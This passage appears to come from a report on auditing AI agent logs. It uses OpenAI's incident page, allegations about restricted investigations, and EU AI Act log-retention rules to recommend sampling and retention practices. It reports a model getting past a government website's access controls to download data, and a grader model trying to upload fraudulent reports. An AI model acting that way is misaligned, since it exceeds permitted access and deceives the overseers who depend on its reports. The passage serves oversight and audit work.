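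The monthly incident counts also cannot show how much the agents' conduct changed, because the agents' opportunities and OpenAI's ability to detect incidents changed too. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but incidents from late summer could easily have been undiscovered in mid-October. The four newest entries on the page all date from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. A real improvement is also possible, since OpenAI says it has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. It has also extended its monitoring to all of its evaluation and reinforcement-learning traffic, which should help it find incidents sooner. The latest incident on the page took place on 6 October.

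Logs that a judge has already checked may contain further incidents. In one June case, an OpenAI model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Forlini reports that the automated grader did not consistently flag this and marked some of the responses correct. In the October case, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. A review of old logs should therefore include a random sample of runs that earlier judges passed.

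Readers also need to know who set the limits of the search. Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigators from looking beyond the Hugging Face breach, but the company denies this, as Seetharaman and colleagues note. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures. These are allegations, and OpenAI's review was not a financial audit. But an outside auditor who faced such a restriction could follow IAASA's steps for handling limits that management imposes.

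A useful incident report would give the number of runs in each month, the share that reviewers searched, and the dates when each incident happened and was discovered. It would also state who set the scope. If reviewers read only some of a month's logs and found nothing, the right conclusion for that month would be "not established".

### How long to keep the logs

Late discoveries are possible only if the logs still exist. A 30-day deletion policy would have erased the records of three of OpenAI's four newly listed June incidents before anyone looked for them.

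The European Union's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit decisions. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use them to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise.

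The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date therefore depends on the kind of system and the amended text, which a company should check before planning an audit.

Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. The earliest incident on OpenAI's page dates from January 2026, and a log from that month, if kept for only six months, would have been gone by the end of July, just as the wider search was beginning. The articles also don't limit the share of runs that may go unrecorded, so a company could keep every log it has for six months and still be unable to show whether its agent followed a rule.

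An ordinary refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, so the shop can choose its own retention period. It could keep the payment and approval entries for two years and delete customers' messages much sooner. That would protect most of the private information and still let auditors check whether the approval rule was followed.
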